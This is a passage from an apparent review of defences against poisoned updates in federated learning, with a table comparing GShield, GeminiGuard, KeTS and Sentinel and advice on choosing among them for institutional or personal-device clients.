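| GShield | An attack-free start | No stated limit; tested up to 25% | Attackers shape the profile, or honest updates drift away from it |
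| GeminiGuard | An honest majority, plus about 50 loosely related examples | Under half; 20% in the main tests | Malicious clients form the majority in a round |
| KeTS | Consistent honest behaviour and lasting identities | No stated limit, but under half for KeTSv2; 20% in the main tests | Consistent attacks pass; scores of honest clients run down |
| Sentinel | Clients' processors and the operator's monitoring code | Any share in principle; not stated for the tests | Clients train correctly on false data, or tamper with hardware |

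### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the clients are institutions or personal devices. Khan and colleagues describe the two common cases. In cross-silo learning, up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round. In cross-device learning, there are thousands to billions of phones or other devices, and the server samples a tiny fraction of them.

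When the members are institutions, such as hospitals in a network, an honest majority is often a reasonable assumption because the network knows its members and can hold them to a contract. Under that assumption, GeminiGuard is the most promising of the five for a server with a few related examples, because the researchers tested it with several kinds of differences between members' data and against an adaptive attack. KeTS is also practical because every hospital takes part in each round, but the server should use KeTSv2 and watch whether honest members' scores decline. If the main worry is outsiders breaking into a member's computers, Sentinel addresses it more directly, but members need suitable hardware.

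If the clients are personal devices and anyone can register, the server should not assume an honest majority, which rules out GeminiGuard and KeTSv2. Plain KeTS is also a poor fit, because most phones return rarely and an attacker can register new ones. LiD-FL tolerates a malicious majority, but only if the server can limit the number of fake clients. Its vote would also have to work with a sample of the phones, which Liu and colleagues did not test. Sentinel is a better fit for a company that controls both the app and which types of device can take part. It stops malware from altering training, but it does not stop users from supplying false data.

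Operators can also combine methods. Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as an addition to defences that examine updates, so a server could verify how clients trained and then apply GeminiGuard, or FLTrust if it has trusted data. The second check might catch some of the poisoned data that the first cannot detect.

A server that has no trusted examples but knows that a few clients are honest can average those clients' updates and use the result as FLTrust's reference update. No data has to leave the clients. The known clients would have to represent the others as well as a trusted dataset would, and their identities would have to stay secret. None of the five papers tested this method, so an operator should test it as they would any other defence.

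If the server has no trusted data, no known honest clients, no verified hardware and no limit on fake registrations, none of these methods gives it a sound basis for accepting updates. Before training starts, the operator should then restrict who can register.
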